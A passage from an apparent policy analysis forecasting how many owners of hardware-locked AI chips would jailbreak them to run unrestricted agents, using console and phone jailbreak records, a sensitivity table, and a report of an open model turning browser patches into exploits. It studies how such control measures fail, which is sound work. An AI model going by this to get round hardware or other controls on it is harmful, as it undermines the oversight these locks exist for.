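This exit could also make the lock look stronger than it is. PC versions of games probably reduced the demand for an Xbox One jailbreak, and open models could likewise reduce the demand for breaking locked AI chips. A chip might then go unbroken for years while the people it was meant to restrain used something else.

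### A rough forecast

The expected share of owners who escape by breaking the lock is the chance of a public break during the chip's useful life, multiplied by the share of owners who would use it. Nobody has published either figure for AI chips, so both have to be estimated from the record of consoles and phones.

Suppose people use the chip for five years. By the survival estimate for the six newer consoles, 42% would still be unbroken at that age, so the chance of a break is 58%. That figure counts full control, but usable tools give much the same answer. Of the five consoles that have been out for at least five years, owners of three got a public jailbreak within that time. For the share of owners, take 2%, which is in the range of most of the published counts. Then:

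0.58 × 0.02 = 0.012

So about 1.2% of owners would get free, or roughly 120,000 people if a company had sold 10 million of these chips. That figure is an average of two very different outcomes. Either nobody publishes a break and almost no one gets free, or somebody publishes one and about 200,000 people use it.

The next table shows the results of changing each assumption alone, and then both together. The low and high chances of a break come from the 95% confidence interval for the consoles. The low share of owners comes from recent counts of phones, and the high share from the highest estimate for early iPhones.

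| Assumption | Chance of a public break | Share of owners who use it | Owners who get free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 58% | 2% | 1.2% |
| People replace the chip after two years | 17% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Lock much stronger than expected | 23% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Lock much weaker than expected | 94% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Owners as uninterested as today's phone owners | 58% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Owners as keen as early iPhone owners | 58% | 12% | 7% |
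| Strong lock and uninterested owners | 23% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Weak lock and keen owners | 94% | 12% | 11% |

The estimate depends most on the share of owners who would use a jailbreak. Raising that share from its low to its high value multiplies the estimate by 120, while doing the same for the chance that the lock is broken multiplies it by about four. If only 2% of owners used a jailbreak, only 2% would be freed, even if the lock were certain to fail.

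Faster hacking with AI would therefore raise the share of owners who get free by less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If such tools doubled the rate at which hackers break devices, from the newer consoles' average of one break per 81 months, the chance of a break within five years would rise from 52% to 77%. The share of owners who get free would then rise from 1.0% to 1.5%. AI would have a larger effect if it also made jailbreaks so easy that many more owners used them.

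The least certain assumption is that people would want an unrestricted agent about as much as they wanted homebrew or free games. They might want it far more if the limits blocked well-paid work. If 40% of owners used a jailbreak when one was available, 23% of all owners would escape control on average, even if the lock were just as strong.

The forecast is also of little use to someone who fears what a single unrestricted agent could do. That person needs to know the chance of any break at all. The estimated chance of a public break is 58%, and the chance of any break is higher because experts also break devices without telling anyone.

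These figures exclude people who escape by running an open model on other hardware. Under the starting assumptions, if one owner in 80 did this, more people would escape that way than by breaking the lock.
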